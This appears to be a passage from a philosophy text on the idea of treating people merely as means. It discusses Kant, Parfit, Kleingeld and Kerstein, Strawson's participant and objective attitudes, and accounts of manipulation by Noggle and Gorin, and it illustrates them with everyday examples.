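It is harder to excuse a salesman who threatens to tell colleagues that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. She thinks he is joking, since almost everyone already knows, and gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. Some philosophers say that he too has only revealed a bad attitude. But unlike the gangster, who is merely disposed to threaten people, the salesman has actually tried to frighten someone, and failing to frighten her doesn't make him innocent.

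### Counting everyone's interests

If merely using someone means ignoring her interests, consequentialists have a direct reply to Kant. Utilitarians think we should do whatever is best for everyone overall, counting each person's well-being equally. A utilitarian who sacrifices one person to save five counts that person's death as a loss, whereas the gangster would not count the coffee seller's death as one.

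*The Mere Means Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, rejects three arguments that the theory treats people merely as means. The first leaves out the word "merely", although Kant's formula is implausible without it. The second is that utilitarians would rather save people who can go on to help others. The third relies on a specifically Kantian view of what it takes to treat someone as an end.

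Parfit reached some similar conclusions in *What We Could Rationally Will*, where he proposes that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. He imagines that an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger called Black, and that rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally choose to keep your leg, but you could also rationally choose to let them save Black, since dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black could not rationally give up her life for your leg. Saving Black is the only choice you could both rationally accept, so the rescuers should save her whether or not you agree.

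The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this to a man standing on a trapdoor above a railway line. A runaway train is heading for five people, and dropping him in front of it would set off its automatic brake. He has good reason to refuse, but he arguably also has sufficient reason to agree, since his death would save five lives. If so, a bystander who opens the trapdoor is not using him merely as a means. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who takes organs from a healthy patient begging for his life may not be using the patient merely as a means either.

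It would also affect the man who uses a bystander as a shield. If the man is alone, one person dies so that another can live, and the bystander has no obvious impartial reason to accept this. If five people are sheltering behind the bystander, he might have such a reason, and the theory could permit them to hold him there.

The consequentialist reply answers the charge that the five are treating the bystander like a sandbag, because they may sincerely count his death as heavily as one of their own. But however carefully they weigh his interests, they give him no say in what they do to him, and Kleingeld thinks this is what Kant objected to. She points out in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* that Kant defined freedom as independence from compulsion by another person's choice.

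A consequentialist could answer that nobody asked the people on the railway line either, and that not everyone can have a say. As Parfit points out, when an act affects several people, at most one of them can choose how the others will act. This is a good objection to giving everyone a veto over anything that affects him. But the rescuers in the earthquake would save Black in the same way if you were not there, so they do not use you when they leave your leg. The people behind the bystander, however, need his body, and one can hold that he should decide whether it is used without giving him a veto over everything else.

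The rule against using people need not be absolute. On Kerstein's view, the reason against using one person against his will might be outweighed if doing so were the only way to save a million people from a nuclear war. Unlike the consequentialist, though, Kerstein thinks this reason still exists after everyone's interests have been counted.

### Answering a person or managing one

Someone who weighs another person's interests and asks for his consent before using him can still go wrong in how she regards him. The philosopher P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes two attitudes people take towards each other. If somebody steps on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness respond to the good or ill will others show us, and belong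 to what Strawson called the participant attitude. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. She may fear or pity him, and may talk or even negotiate with him, but Strawson wrote that she "cannot reason with him".

Suppose the café owner's employee is late every Monday. The owner can complain and ask her why. The employee may apologise, or she may answer that the first bus does not arrive until ten past seven and that the owner should have known this when setting the hours. The owner then has to decide whether the employee is right. Alternatively, the owner can say nothing and set the staff room clock ten minutes fast. This may work better and cause less unpleasantness, but the employee never gets the chance to show that the hours are unreasonable.

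Strawson thought the objective attitude was sometimes acceptable. People take it towards very young children and those with severe mental disturbances. They also take it for a while towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved with them. He doubted that anyone could take it towards everybody all the time.

The distinction between the objective and participant attitudes does not match the tests of consent. A doctor may take an objective view of a patient's panic and still refuse to treat him without his agreement, while a man may feel real gratitude towards a friend he is cheating. The participant attitude is closer to addressing someone as a subject, as Muni the gorilla seemed to do when she looked people in the eye, but it also requires the speaker to be open to a reply.

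### Why manipulation works through the mind

Someone can take the objective attitude toward a person and still consider that person's beliefs and desires. Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behavior from beliefs and desires, is equally useful for persuading a driver and for exploiting his weaknesses.

Suppose a passenger wants her driver to go faster. She can tell him truthfully that her flight leaves in an hour, or she can tell him this when it leaves in three. She can mention that another driver did the trip in 20 minutes, expecting him to speed up out of pride, or she can sigh and look at her watch until he feels guilty. All four methods work by changing what he believes, wants or feels, rather than by controlling the car directly, but only the first seems straightforwardly to give him a reason to go faster.

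In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compared manipulation to adjusting someone's psychological levers. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. For example, we should believe what the evidence supports and feel guilty only about what we have done wrong. Manipulators try to make people fall short of these standards. The passenger who lies about her flight gives the driver a false belief, and the one who sighs makes him feel guilty when he has done nothing wrong. A passenger who made him feel guilty for deliberately taking the long way round would not be manipulating him, because his guilt would fit the facts.

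Manipulation may seem to treat a mind as a mechanism because the manipulator chooses her words as a machine operator chooses a lever, by whether they will produce the right result. Their truth or relevance matters to her only if it affects whether they work. Suppose a passenger tells her driver to hurry because she might miss her flight, and he replies that there is ice on the road. If she was giving him a reason, she now has to consider whether catching the flight is worth the risk, whereas a manipulator learns only that her remark didn't work and tries another.

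The driver remains an agentive means while she manipulates him, because his pride would be useless to her if he could not work out for himself how to go faster. She tries to control which considerations he acts on, and she usually has to hide this from him. If she told him that she had mentioned the other driver only to hurt his pride, he would probably slow down. Like the false promise, manipulation therefore tends to fail the consent tests because the driver cannot refuse an influence he does not know about.

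Influences that bypass someone's judgement are not always manipulative, because people sometimes ask for them. A patient who is afraid of needles may want the nurse to distract him. In Parfit's more drastic example, patients before the discovery of anaesthetics could rationally agree in advance that the surgeon should keep operating, no matter what they said during the operation, because they knew that pain would distort their judgement.

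Good arguments raise the opposite difficulty. Moti Gorin has argued that manipulators do not always interfere with people's reasoning. Suppose a politician gives voters a sound argument for a new hospital, but only because a poll has shown that it persuades people. If a racist rumour had polled better, he would have spread that instead. He regards the voters as the gangster regards the coffee seller, but like her, they have received what they were owed. They can check the argument and vote for the hospital because of it, though they also have reason to check what he tells them next.
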